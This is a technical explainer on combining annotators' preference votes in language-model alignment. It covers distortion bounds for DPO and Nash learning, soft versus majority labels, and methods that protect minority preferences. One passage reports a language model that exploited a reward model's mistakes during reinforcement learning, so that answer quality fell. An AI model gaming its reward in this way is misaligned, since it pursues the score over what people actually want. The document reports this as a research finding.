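*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss with **distortion**, a concept from voting theory. Each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. For any population, the highest average utility that a permitted model could reach can be divided by the average utility that the method's model reaches. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, a permitted model could give people twice as much utility on average.

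The results depend on how reliably people's votes follow their utilities, which is measured by a parameter $\kappa$. Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to DPO's $\beta$. A person votes for $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y) - u(y')))$. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6.

When each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

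$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 2.34 for $\kappa = 4.6$. A population of the kind used in the proof shows why. Suppose 19% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 81% value that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every pairwise vote then comes out at almost exactly 50:50. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, but nothing in the votes distinguishes it. With many responses to choose from, a method would find it only by luck.

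**Nash learning from human feedback** achieves this best possible guarantee. It starts from a preference model, which predicts the share of people who prefer one response to another, and doesn't reduce those predictions to one reward per response. As *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out, training then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

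Nash learning sets up a game between two models, each trained to write the response that people prefer. At the solution, a Nash equilibrium, no rival model can win more than half the votes. Without a reference model, if one response beats every other head-to-head, the solution is to give that response every time. In the three-response example, Nash learning chooses $y_2$, whether or not $y_3$ is available. If three responses form a cycle, each losing to another by the same margin, it gives each one a third of the time. In practice, a penalty also keeps both models close to the reference model.

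DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis, and its bounds are worse:

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $\kappa/2$ | About $\kappa/2$ |
| DPO and RLHF | Between about $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

The approximations apply when $\kappa$ is large. At $\kappa = 4.6$, the exact upper bound on the distortion of DPO without a limit is 5.5. If developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, the distortion of DPO with a limit has no upper bound.

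The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses that people compare and the ones the model can write. Take $\kappa = 4.6$ again and three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$:

| | Utility of $a$ | Utility of $b$ | Utility of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Suppose $c$ makes up 99% of the sampled responses, so people almost always compare $a$ and $b$ with $c$. Then $b$ wins 4.9% of the time and $a$ wins 4.4%, because the small group votes for $b$ so reliably. DPO therefore ranks $b$ above $a$, although 69% of people would choose $a$ over $b$. This is harmless if the model can write $c$. But if the trained model has to stay close to a reference model that almost never writes $c$, DPO moves it towards $b$, which has about a fifth of the average utility of $a$.

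Such a mismatch is plausible when the preference pairs come from other models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large DPO's distortion is with a limit when the pairs come from the reference model itself. Their bounds also describe the worst possible population rather than a typical one.

Ratings of real preferences suggest smaller losses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated votes from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, worse than the 1.12 from serving the four coffees at random. It raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. A method that knew people's group memberships and could serve the groups differently reached 1.08. The study shows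 that a good guarantee for the population doesn't protect each group within it, though it didn't test DPO or any language model.

### Is average utility the right goal?

Nash learning does not help the minority in the 90:10 example. There are only two responses and $y_2$ gets 56% of the votes, so Nash learning without a reference model would choose $y_2$ every time. Its guarantee limits how much average utility it can lose, but doesn't remove the loss.

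Calling this outcome a failure assumes that strong preferences should count for more. Majority rule deliberately gives everyone an equal vote, partly because people could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating. Some people may instead want to prioritize the worst off, even if average utility falls. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary for serving a diverse population, but not sufficient. Shirali and colleagues, who use average utility as their target, call the choice of aggregation "inherently a social and policy question". In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that each group's weight should be decided democratically.

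Votes also restrict which goals developers can pursue. Each vote depends only on the difference between one person's rewards for two responses, so votes can't show who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted averages of people's rewards therefore give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the votes. Distortion has a related weakness because it depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. In the example with the undetectable response, adding 1 to every utility would leave the votes unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.3 to 1.1.

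Even the average depends on a questionable measure of strength. The Bradley-Terry model estimates strength of preference from consistency, so someone who chooses $y_2$ 99 times in 100 appears to have a much stronger preference than someone who chooses it 60 times. But consistency also depends on how carefully people annotate, so a careful annotator with a mild preference can appear to have a stronger one than a careless annotator who feels strongly. Repeated votes can't separate these two causes, so developers who want to count strength of preference would have to ask about it directly, for example with ratings, and decide how to compare different people's scales.

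## Which way of combining annotators' votes trains the better model?

DPO's Borda-like ranking depends on the training data containing people's votes in their original proportions. Developers often combine the votes before training, and the rule they use determines what DPO learns from a pair of answers that annotators disagree about. Using all the votes tends to help a model predict how people's votes will split, but it doesn't reliably improve the answers the model writes.

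### Six rules for one set of votes

Take the ten votes on the necklace answers, seven for the short one and three for the long one, and suppose the annotators also rated both answers from 1 to 5. The seven gave the short answer a 4 and the long one a 3. The three gave the long answer a 5 and the short one a 2. Developers could turn these judgements into training data in six ways:

| Rule | Training data for this pair | Margin of an unconstrained model, towards the short answer |
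|---|---|---|
| Keep every vote | Seven copies with the short answer chosen, three with the long one | 0.85 |
| Soft label | One pair with a target of 0.7 for the short answer | 0.85 |
| Majority label | One pair with the short answer chosen | Grows without limit |
| Average the ratings | One pair with the long answer chosen, by 3.6 to 3.4 | Falls without limit |
| One random annotator | One pair, with a 70% chance that the short answer is the chosen one | Grows or falls without limit |
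| Unanimous pairs only | None | Depends only on other pairs |

Averaging the ratings reverses the majority's choice because the three dissenters feel more strongly. Averaging is the only rule in the table that counts strength of preference, and it assumes everyone uses the scale the same way.

### When do all the votes and the soft label give the same result?

Suppose a pair has $n$ votes, and a share $p$ of them favours the short answer. With $\ell(m)$ as the DPO loss for a vote for the short answer, keeping every vote gives a total loss of

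$$np\,\ell(m) + n(1-p)\,\ell(-m) = n\big[p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the soft-label loss. If every pair has the same number of votes, $n$ is a constant and the two rules have the same optimum. If the number varies, keeping every vote gives more weight to pairs with more votes. In a dataset with three to five annotators per pair, a pair with five votes would count about 1.7 times as much as a pair with three. Developers can remove this difference by dividing each vote's loss by the number of votes on its pair.

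Drawing one vote at random also gives the soft-label loss on average, because the loss is $\ell(m)$ with probability $p$ and $\ell(-m)$ otherwise, but individual updates are noisier. At a margin of 0.85, the soft label has a gradient weight of zero, while a single vote has a weight of 0.3 if it is for the short answer and −0.7 if it is for the long one. These weights average to zero only over many draws. Their variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for a 70:30 vote and zero for a unanimous one.

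Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested how much this noise matters in image classification. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with many people's votes on what each one shows. They trained a standard image-recognition network on 80% of the images for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. One version used soft labels, another drew a new vote for each image at every epoch, and a third cycled through each image's recorded votes.

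With the full set of votes, the soft label and the random draw performed almost identically. Their log losses against the vote shares on new images were 0.510 and 0.505 (lower is better), while majority labels scored 0.728. Label smoothing, the technique behind cDPO, scored 0.626. That is about half of the soft label's improvement over majority labels, so the rest came from knowing how people had divided on each image.

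With fewer votes, individual votes did slightly better than soft labels:

| Votes per image | Soft label | New random vote each epoch | Cycling through the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

A soft label based on five votes is only a rough estimate of what most people would say, and a network can memorise it. The noise from changing labels may make memorising it harder. The gains were larger for images whose few votes gave a poor estimate of the full distribution, which fits this explanation. But all three methods did worse with 50 votes than with 25. More votes should not make results worse, so chance differences between runs were about as large as the effect. The study used five runs per setting, and none of the individual differences remained significant after correction for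 multiple comparisons.

The random votes worked well only because they kept changing. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each draw for 5, 10 or 50 epochs, the log loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. DPO training often lasts only one to three epochs, so random draws would miss most of a pair's votes. Soft labels or a full set of votes are probably safer for DPO, although the study didn't test language models.

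### Five rules tested on language models

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared all of these rules except the soft label. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 prompt-response pairs, an average of 3.1 per pair.

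Across the five qualities, raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases. Any difference counted, even between "disagree" and "strongly disagree", so serious conflict was less common than this.

The researchers used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all of them "uncensored" versions with few or no safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each model's answers from 0 to 1. As a check, two human experts assessed 50 responses and agreed with the automatic scores on toxicity and emotional awareness 85% of the time. These are the average changes in toxicity from the original models:

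| Rule | Labels left for training (calculated) | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One random rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority vote, and about six times as much as training only on items where annotators were unanimous. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between annotators contains meaningful information, which majority voting suppresses.

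### Was it the disagreement or the amount of data?

The rules leave very different amounts of training data. Ali and colleagues don't report the training-set sizes, so the figures in the middle column are inferred from the numbers of ratings and items. Majority voting leaves about a third as many labels as keeping every rating, and the unanimous rule leaves about a twentieth. DPO needs pairs, so the researchers had to match higher-rated responses with lower-rated ones, and the number of pairs may differ even more between rules than the number of labels.

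The random-rater result suggests that the amount of data matters a lot. Picking one rater per item keeps dissenting ratings at roughly their original share, so the expected loss is about the same as with all ratings. Yet toxicity fell by 0.096 less than with all ratings, and this gap must come mainly from having fewer labels and from the randomness of the picks. The same causes could also explain the gap between majority voting and keeping all ratings, which is smaller, at 0.084.

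Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both leave one label per item. Averaging reduced toxicity about 45% more than majority voting did, and it did almost as well as keeping all the ratings. The difference between averaging and majority voting can't be due to the number of labels, but it might be due to the number of usable pairs, because two responses with the same rounded average have no winner.

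Even so, averaging would probably work better if all the disagreement were error. Suppose a response deserves a 2 for toxicity, and three careless raters give it 1, 2 and 4. The average is 2.33, which rounds to the correct answer. Majority voting has no winner, so it picks one of the three ratings at random and is wrong two times out of three.

Such ties can be common with so few raters. Two raters who disagree always tie, and three who rated at random on a five-point scale would all give different ratings 48% of the time. The real share should be lower because people agreed more often than they would by chance. When a tie includes every rating, majority voting and the random-rater rule do the same thing, which may be why their results are so close.

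Averaging also uses the strength of each rating, but a second experiment suggests that strength mattered less. When Ali and colleagues kept all the ratings but reduced the five-point scale to "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", toxicity still fell by 0.225, compared with 0.242 on the full scale. With a two-point scale it fell by 0.198, but that version had less data because it dropped every neutral rating. Even so, it did better than majority voting on the full scale.

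A better test of whether disagreement helps would keep one training example per rating but replace each rating with the item's majority label. This would change only the dissenting ratings, leaving the size of the training set and the weight of each item the same.

### Lower toxicity does not mean that minorities keep their influence

Ali and colleagues write that inclusive approaches improve safety instead of competing with it, but their experiment measured only safety. GPT-4o-mini judged every answer by one definition of toxicity, so its scores don't show whether the people who had disagreed with the majority were happier with the result.

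On some items, the dissenters may have found a response *less* toxic than the majority did, and a model that reflected their view would score worse on this test. The study found a similar difference between men and women, although neither group is a small minority. Men's odds of giving a high toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and models trained on men's ratings wrote answers that scored 0.035 higher for toxicity than models trained on women's. Giving men's ratings more weight would make the model represent men better and raise its measured toxicity.

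### Soft labels against majority labels in preference data

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the soft label directly with the majority label, using several people's votes on pairs of chatbot responses. They trained separate reward models instead of using DPO, but with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They used the same number of training pairs for both rules, which avoids the main problem with the toxicity experiment.

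These are the results for reward models based on Llama 3.2 3B, on two standard test sets:

| Training data | Test set | Accuracy, soft label | Accuracy, majority label | Brier score, soft label | Brier score, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
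| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

The soft label did better on both accuracy and Brier score in three of the four comparisons. Its largest advantage was in calibration on PPE-P after training on MultiPref. The largest difference in accuracy was on RewardBench, where the soft label did worse, so the results don't show that soft labels generally improve accuracy.

The soft-label models also had smaller margins, as expected from the loss. This may help when developers use the reward model to train a language model. Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B with reinforcement learning against reward models based on MultiPref. With the majority-label reward model, answer quality soon fell because the language model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Quality held up better with the soft-label reward model. The two reward models did about equally well when the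 researchers used them only to pick the best of several finished answers, which gives less opportunity to exploit mistakes. Another reward model judged answer quality in both tests, so people might not have seen the same difference.

### Geometric-averaged DPO trains less on close votes

A soft label limits how far a model moves towards the majority's answer. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that this limit can make the model's written answers worse. The paper's proposed loss removes the limit but makes the model learn more slowly from close votes.

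Geometric-averaged DPO replaces the probability of the majority's response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. If the response has a share $p$ of the votes, the average is

$$\pi(y_1 \mid x)^{p}\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)^{1-p}.$$

For the other response, the two exponents change places. After the same replacement in the reference model, most of the terms cancel, and the loss becomes

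$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big).$$

A unanimous vote has $2p-1 = 1$, which gives ordinary DPO. A 70:30 vote multiplies the margin by 0.4, and an even vote multiplies it by zero, so the pair has no effect. The gradient weight is $(2p-1)\,\sigma\big(-(2p-1)m\big)$. For a 70:30 vote, the three losses compare as follows:

| Current margin | DPO on the majority label | Soft label | Geometric-averaged DPO |
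|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.09 |

The soft label and geometric averaging start with the same weight, but the soft label stops pushing when the model's margin matches the vote. Geometric averaging keeps pushing towards the majority's answer, and at a margin of 3 it pushes harder than ordinary DPO. With geometric averaging, the size of the majority affects how fast an unconstrained model moves but not where it ends up, so the method suits near ties. If the 30% firmly prefer the long answer, their votes only slow the model's move away from it.

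The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model from 2023. They compared the three losses by the share of prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to one from the larger PaLM 2-L:

| Training data | DPO | Soft label | Geometric-averaged DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
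| Plans for everyday tasks | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| The same plans, without labels of 0.8 or more | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric averaging beat DPO by two to three points on every dataset. The soft label did no better than DPO on most datasets and fell far behind on the everyday plans, especially without the more confident labels. But the soft-label model was the most accurate on average at predicting which of two plans the rater would prefer.

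The paper describes an objective mismatch, in which a model can learn the vote shares correctly and still give a poor answer most often because the reference model strongly favours it. A toy example with 100 possible actions shows the effect, but it uses the equivalent of $\beta = 1$. At that value, a 70:30 vote multiplies the odds of the preferred response by only 2.3, compared with about 4,800 at $\beta = 0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ might therefore have helped the soft label in the experiments too. The best $\beta$ for geometric averaging on the plans was 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

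PaLM 2-L, not human annotators, supplied the soft labels for these results, based on the probability it gave to each of the two possible choices. It also judged the win rates, which favors methods that learn its preferences. A model's uncertainty about a pair may not match how people would divide over it. The results support geometric averaging as a way to handle a rater's doubt, but they are weak evidence about disagreement between people.

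### Single labels can beat soft labels when the scores are noisy

In *ADPO*, a study of "anchored DPO", Wang (2025) also found that soft labels often did worse than hard ones. Wang trained very small networks, with at most 260,000 parameters, to choose the best of four options. Both kinds of label came from adding noise to the options' known true scores. A hard label recorded only which option had the higher noisy score, while a soft label converted the difference between the noisy scores into a probability.

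For pairs, the anchored loss is the ordinary soft-label DPO loss written in different notation. The "standard DPO" baseline has no reference term in the paper's formulas, so the reported gains of 12% to 79% are not gains over DPO as usually defined. The comparison between hard and soft labels within anchored DPO is still useful because only the labels differ.

Wang tested four kinds of disturbance at three levels of severity, with ten runs each. The score was the average probability that the trained network gave to the best option. Hard labels did better in eight of the twelve settings, but their overall average was only 76.4%, against 74.8% for soft labels:

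| Disturbance | Hard label, mild to severe | Soft label, mild to severe |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise with outliers | 76.7%, 79.0%, 77.0% | 69.2%, 72.8%, 70.2% |
| Different conditions in training and testing | 79.4%, 77.6%, 79.3% | 84.1%, 77.2%, 76.7% |
| Deliberately flipped labels | 78.9%, 73.0%, 75.6% | 75.1%, 74.8%, 69.7% |
| Noise with frequent extreme values | 75.2%, 70.0%, 74.6% | 72.4%, 77.5%, 78.4% |

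The only consistent advantage was for hard labels under random noise with outliers, where they led by six to eight points. Wang recommends soft labels when conditions change between training and testing, but soft labels led clearly only in the mild version of that test and trailed in the other two.

Wang suggests that hard labels give a more decisive signal, while conflicting noise pulls soft labels towards 50%. Another possible reason is that the soft labels depended on the size of a noisy score difference, so an outlier could turn a near tie into a label of almost 100%. With votes, one mistaken annotator out of ten can shift the share by only ten percentage points. He also warns that soft labels may do better with real disagreement between annotators, which the study didn't include.

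### A gain on contested items can cost accuracy on unanimous ones

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, studied real disagreement, though in classification rather than preference training. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, three native speakers judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

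The researchers trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels, and on the three annotators' separate judgements. They measured how well each version predicted the majority label with macro-F1, which averages performance on sexist and non-sexist comments and where 1 is perfect. They also measured how far the predicted share of "sexist" votes was from the real one. When trained on all three dialects, the two models averaged:

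| Training labels | Macro-F1 | Average error in the predicted vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.765 | 24.8 percentage points |
| Soft label | 0.774 | 23.1 percentage points |
| Each annotator's own label | 0.774 | 22.4 percentage points |

The differences in macro-F1 are within the variation between training runs. Soft labels brought the predicted vote shares slightly closer to the real ones on average, but predictions improved only on contested comments and got worse on unanimous ones.

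This would happen if the models couldn't distinguish contested comments from unanimous ones. Suppose two comments look the same to a model, but all three annotators called the first sexist and only two called the second sexist. A model trained on majority labels learns to predict 100% for both, which is right for the first and 33 points too high for the second. With soft labels, the best single prediction is 83%. This halves the error on the contested comment but raises the error on the unanimous one from 0 to 17 points, so the average error is unchanged.

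Bazaid and Zubiaga found that neither soft labels nor separate labels for each annotator let the models reliably identify contested comments. With such small panels, some disagreements may come from one annotator's mistake, which the model couldn't detect from the text. A soft label can improve predictions on contested comments without this drawback only if the text contains some clue that people will disagree.

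## How is the retention of minority preferences measured, and which methods retain them?

Better predictions on contested items don't guarantee that people in the minority get answers they want. Researchers check whether they do by either scoring a model separately for each group or comparing the spread of its answers with the spread of people's preferences. Methods designed to protect minorities differ in what they protect, and nearly all need more information than anonymous votes contain.

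### Measures that can detect a lost minority

- **Accuracy by group** is the share of a group's test pairs on which the model favours the response that the group's members chose. **Worst-group accuracy** is the lowest of these figures, and the **gap between groups** is the highest minus the lowest.
- **Margin by group** is the average implicit margin on the pairs that a group labelled.
- **Distance from the population** compares how often the model gives each answer with how often people prefer it.
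- **Collapse scores** count the errors in which a model replaces a user's own preference with a more popular one.

A common choice for the distance is the Jensen-Shannon distance. If $P$ is the population's distribution of answers, $Q$ is the model's and $M$ is the average of the two, it is

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\, d_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\, d_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)}.$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no answer in common. Natural logarithms make every value 17% smaller, so distances from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same base.

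Suppose that 80% of users want the short answer to the necklace question and 20% want the long one. Here are four possible models, where an answer counts as correct if it is the one the user wanted:

| Model | Accuracy on everyone | Accuracy on the majority | Accuracy on the minority | Gap | Distance (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the short answer | 80% | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0.33 |
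| Gives the short answer 80% of the time | 68% | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 0 |
| Gives the short answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.27 |
| Knows what each user wants | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The 68% in the second row is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$. More generally, a model that gives the short answer with probability $q$ has a pooled accuracy of $0.2 + 0.6q$. Pooled accuracy therefore rises as the model gives the long answer, which the minority prefers, less often, and it is highest when the model never gives that answer.

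The other measures lead to different replacements, so developers who choose a measure are also choosing a goal. Among models that can't tell users apart, the coin flip has the highest worst-group accuracy, while the model that answers in proportion has the lowest distance.

Accuracy on recorded pairs is an even cruder measure. A model with no information about the user has one implicit margin per pair, so when two groups prefer opposite responses in the same pair, accuracy is 100% for one group and 0% for the other. The two groups' margins are also equal in size and opposite in sign. If DPO learns the 80:20 split exactly, the margin is 1.39 on the majority's label and −1.39 on the minority's.

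### Negative minority margins under DPO

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tracked margins by group during DPO training. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote a response for every answer option. In each preference pair, the opinion in the chosen response followed the country's survey shares, while the one in the rejected response was random.

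Yao and colleagues trained two models, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. In both, the margin grew on pairs whose chosen response expressed the most popular opinion, but on pairs where it expressed the least popular opinion, the margin stayed negative and fell further. They conclude that DPO has difficulty learning minority preferences.

The negative sign alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. When one survey question asked how well the European Union was responding to climate change, 56% answered "somewhat good job", 24% "somewhat bad job", 8% "very bad job" and 6% "very good job", and the other 6% didn't know or refused to answer. If the rejected opinions are drawn evenly from the other options, an opinion with share $p_i$ wins a fraction $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ of its comparisons with an opinion with share $p_j$. The Bradley-Terry model fits these comparisons perfectly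 when each opinion's reward is $\log p_i$.

A model that had learned the shares perfectly would have an average margin of 1.8 on pairs where "somewhat good job" was chosen and −1.0 on pairs where "very good job" was chosen. The margin for "very good job" should be negative because only 6% of people hold that opinion.

The damage appears when the model writes its answers. With one response per opinion, the ideal DPO model gives opinion $b$ with a probability proportional to

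$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\; p_b^{1/\beta}.$$

If supervised fine-tuning has taught the reference model to express each opinion $b$ at its share $p_b$, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}}(b) = p_b$, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model's probability of expressing $b$ is proportional to $p_b^{11}$. The 56:24 ratio between the two most popular opinions becomes about 11,000 to 1. The margins match the votes, but the model almost always expresses the most popular opinion.

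The distances that Yao and colleagues measured point the same way. Lower is better:

| Country | GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned only | GPT-2 Large, DPO | GPT-2 Large, new method | Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned only | Pythia-2.8B, DPO | Pythia-2.8B, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
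| South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

In all six comparisons, the DPO model was further from the country's opinions than the model that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

### Predicting the belief before the response

The new method in the table is **group distributional preference optimisation**. (Its abbreviation, GDPO, is also in use for geometric-averaged DPO.) It divides writing an answer into two steps. The model first produces a marker for a belief $b$, such as "very bad job", and then a response that expresses it:

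$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(b \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid b, x).$$

Training uses a separate loss for each step. A calibration loss moves the probability of each belief marker towards the share of the population that holds that belief. The ordinary DPO loss then trains the responses, with the chosen belief included in the input.

For the 80:20 population, the first loss teaches the model to start with the "short" marker 80% of the time. The second teaches it to prefer the short answer after the "short" marker and the long answer after the "long" marker. The two groups' votes no longer conflict because they apply to different inputs.

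With this method, margins rose for both the most and the least popular opinions. They can't be compared directly with DPO's negative minority margins, because the model now receives the belief and only has to identify which response matches it. The distances, which are better evidence, fell below those of the fine-tuned model in every country, and for Pythia-2.8B they were about a quarter or less of DPO's.

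In an ablation, the calibration loss alone greatly reduced the distance, while the preference loss alone did not. The improvement in the spread of opinions therefore comes from training directly on the survey shares, which DPO did not use.

The distance is also calculated only from the belief markers, and the text that follows doesn't always agree with them. GPT-4o checked whether each response contained the predicted opinion. With the new method, 47% to 63% of responses did, depending on the country and model, compared with 36% to 47% for DPO. The spread of opinions in the responses users read could therefore be quite different from the measured one.

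Yao and colleagues also show an answer to the European Union question in which their method produced "very bad job", the 8% opinion. A single answer is weak evidence of proportions, since a model that matched the real distribution would give this one 8 times in 100. A second experiment used Amazon customers' reviews of 692 films, with the star rating as the belief. The new method again came closest to the real distribution of ratings on both models, so its advantage isn't limited to text written by GPT-3.5.

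Developers using this method need to know the belief behind every training response and the share of the population that holds each belief. Many preference datasets record neither, and Yao and colleagues suggest inferring beliefs with software that detects the stance of a text. The method also needs a separate model for each population, but developers don't need to know who is asking.

### Protecting the worst-served group

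Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, aim for a more equal quality of service. **Group-robust preference optimisation** (abbreviated GRPO, like the unrelated group relative policy optimisation) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-served group:

$$\min_\pi \max_g\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g),$$

where $D_g$ contains the votes of group $g$. The method also adds the group's name or description to each prompt.

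In practice, training adjusts a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group alongside the model:

1. Draw a preference pair from the dataset and note which group it came from.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta N \ell / N_g)$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss, $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the number of pairs and $N_g$ is the number from the group.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
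4. Update the model on the pair, with the gradient multiplied by $\alpha_g N / N_g$.

Dividing by $N_g$ cancels the effect of group size, so a group gains weight only if its loss is high. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 for the majority and 1.2 for the minority, with $\eta = 0.1$. If the two groups start with equal weights, then after ten rounds at these losses, ignoring random variation, the minority has 71% of the weight and the majority has 29%.

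The prompt needs to include the group's name when groups disagree. Without it, the majority's loss on the necklace pair is $\ell(m)$ and the minority's is $\ell(-m)$. The larger loss is minimized at $m = 0$, so training to minimize it would leave the model's original preference unchanged, whether the minority was 20% of users or 1%. With the name, the model can have a different margin for each group and fit both groups' preferences.

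Ramesh and colleagues first tested the robust method on artificial data with two groups and 300 pairs. When the groups differed in size but not in the spread of responses they compared, weighting each group's pairs by the inverse of its size worked nearly as well. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, that weighting had no effect, while the robust method reduced the worst group's error.

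They then trained Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan (309 to 712 items per country), using IPO's squared loss instead of the DPO loss. The paper's charts, averaged over five runs, show that the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the worst-served country, and that its losses varied less between countries.

The weights rose for the two countries on which the model was least accurate before preference training. These were Egypt and Japan, if the charts number the countries in the order the text lists them. Both have more data than India or China, so the worst-served group is not necessarily a small one.

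However, Ramesh and colleagues took each country's most popular answer as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one. For the European Union question, the chosen response would always be "somewhat good job", and the answers of the other 44% could appear only as rejected responses. The experiment therefore preserves differences between countries but not the spread of opinion within each one. Yao and colleagues used the same survey data to preserve that spread, one country at a time.

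Using one winner per country is practical because, with individual votes, even a perfect model has a high loss on a group whose members disagree. If a group splits 60:40 on every pair, the lowest achievable average loss is 0.67, compared with 0.20 for a group that splits 95:5. Group-robust training would therefore keep adding weight to the divided group after the model had learned everything it could about that group.

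### MaxMin-RLHF and the search for a compromise

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the same principle to rewards. It doesn't need votes labelled by group. An expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between assigning each voter to the group whose reward model best fits their choices and refitting each group's reward model $r_g$. The language model then learns to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

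$$\max_\pi \min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big],$$

with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Unlike group-robust preference optimisation, it looks for one way of answering that every group can accept.

Suppose a third necklace answer covers the main considerations in about 120 words:

| Answer | Reward for the majority (80%) | Reward for the minority (20%) | Average | Lower of the two |
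|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Long | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The average favours the short answer. The max-min rule picks the medium one, so the majority loses 0.3 and the minority gets 0.6. Without a medium answer, the rule would pick the short and long answers equally often.

A weakness of the rule is that developers can't tell from votes alone who is worst off. If the minority's rewards were all 1 higher, every vote would stay the same, but the rule would choose the short answer. Developers therefore need another way to put rewards on a common scale. Group-robust preference optimisation avoids this problem by comparing groups' losses, but a loss measures how well the model fits a group's votes, not how satisfied its members are.

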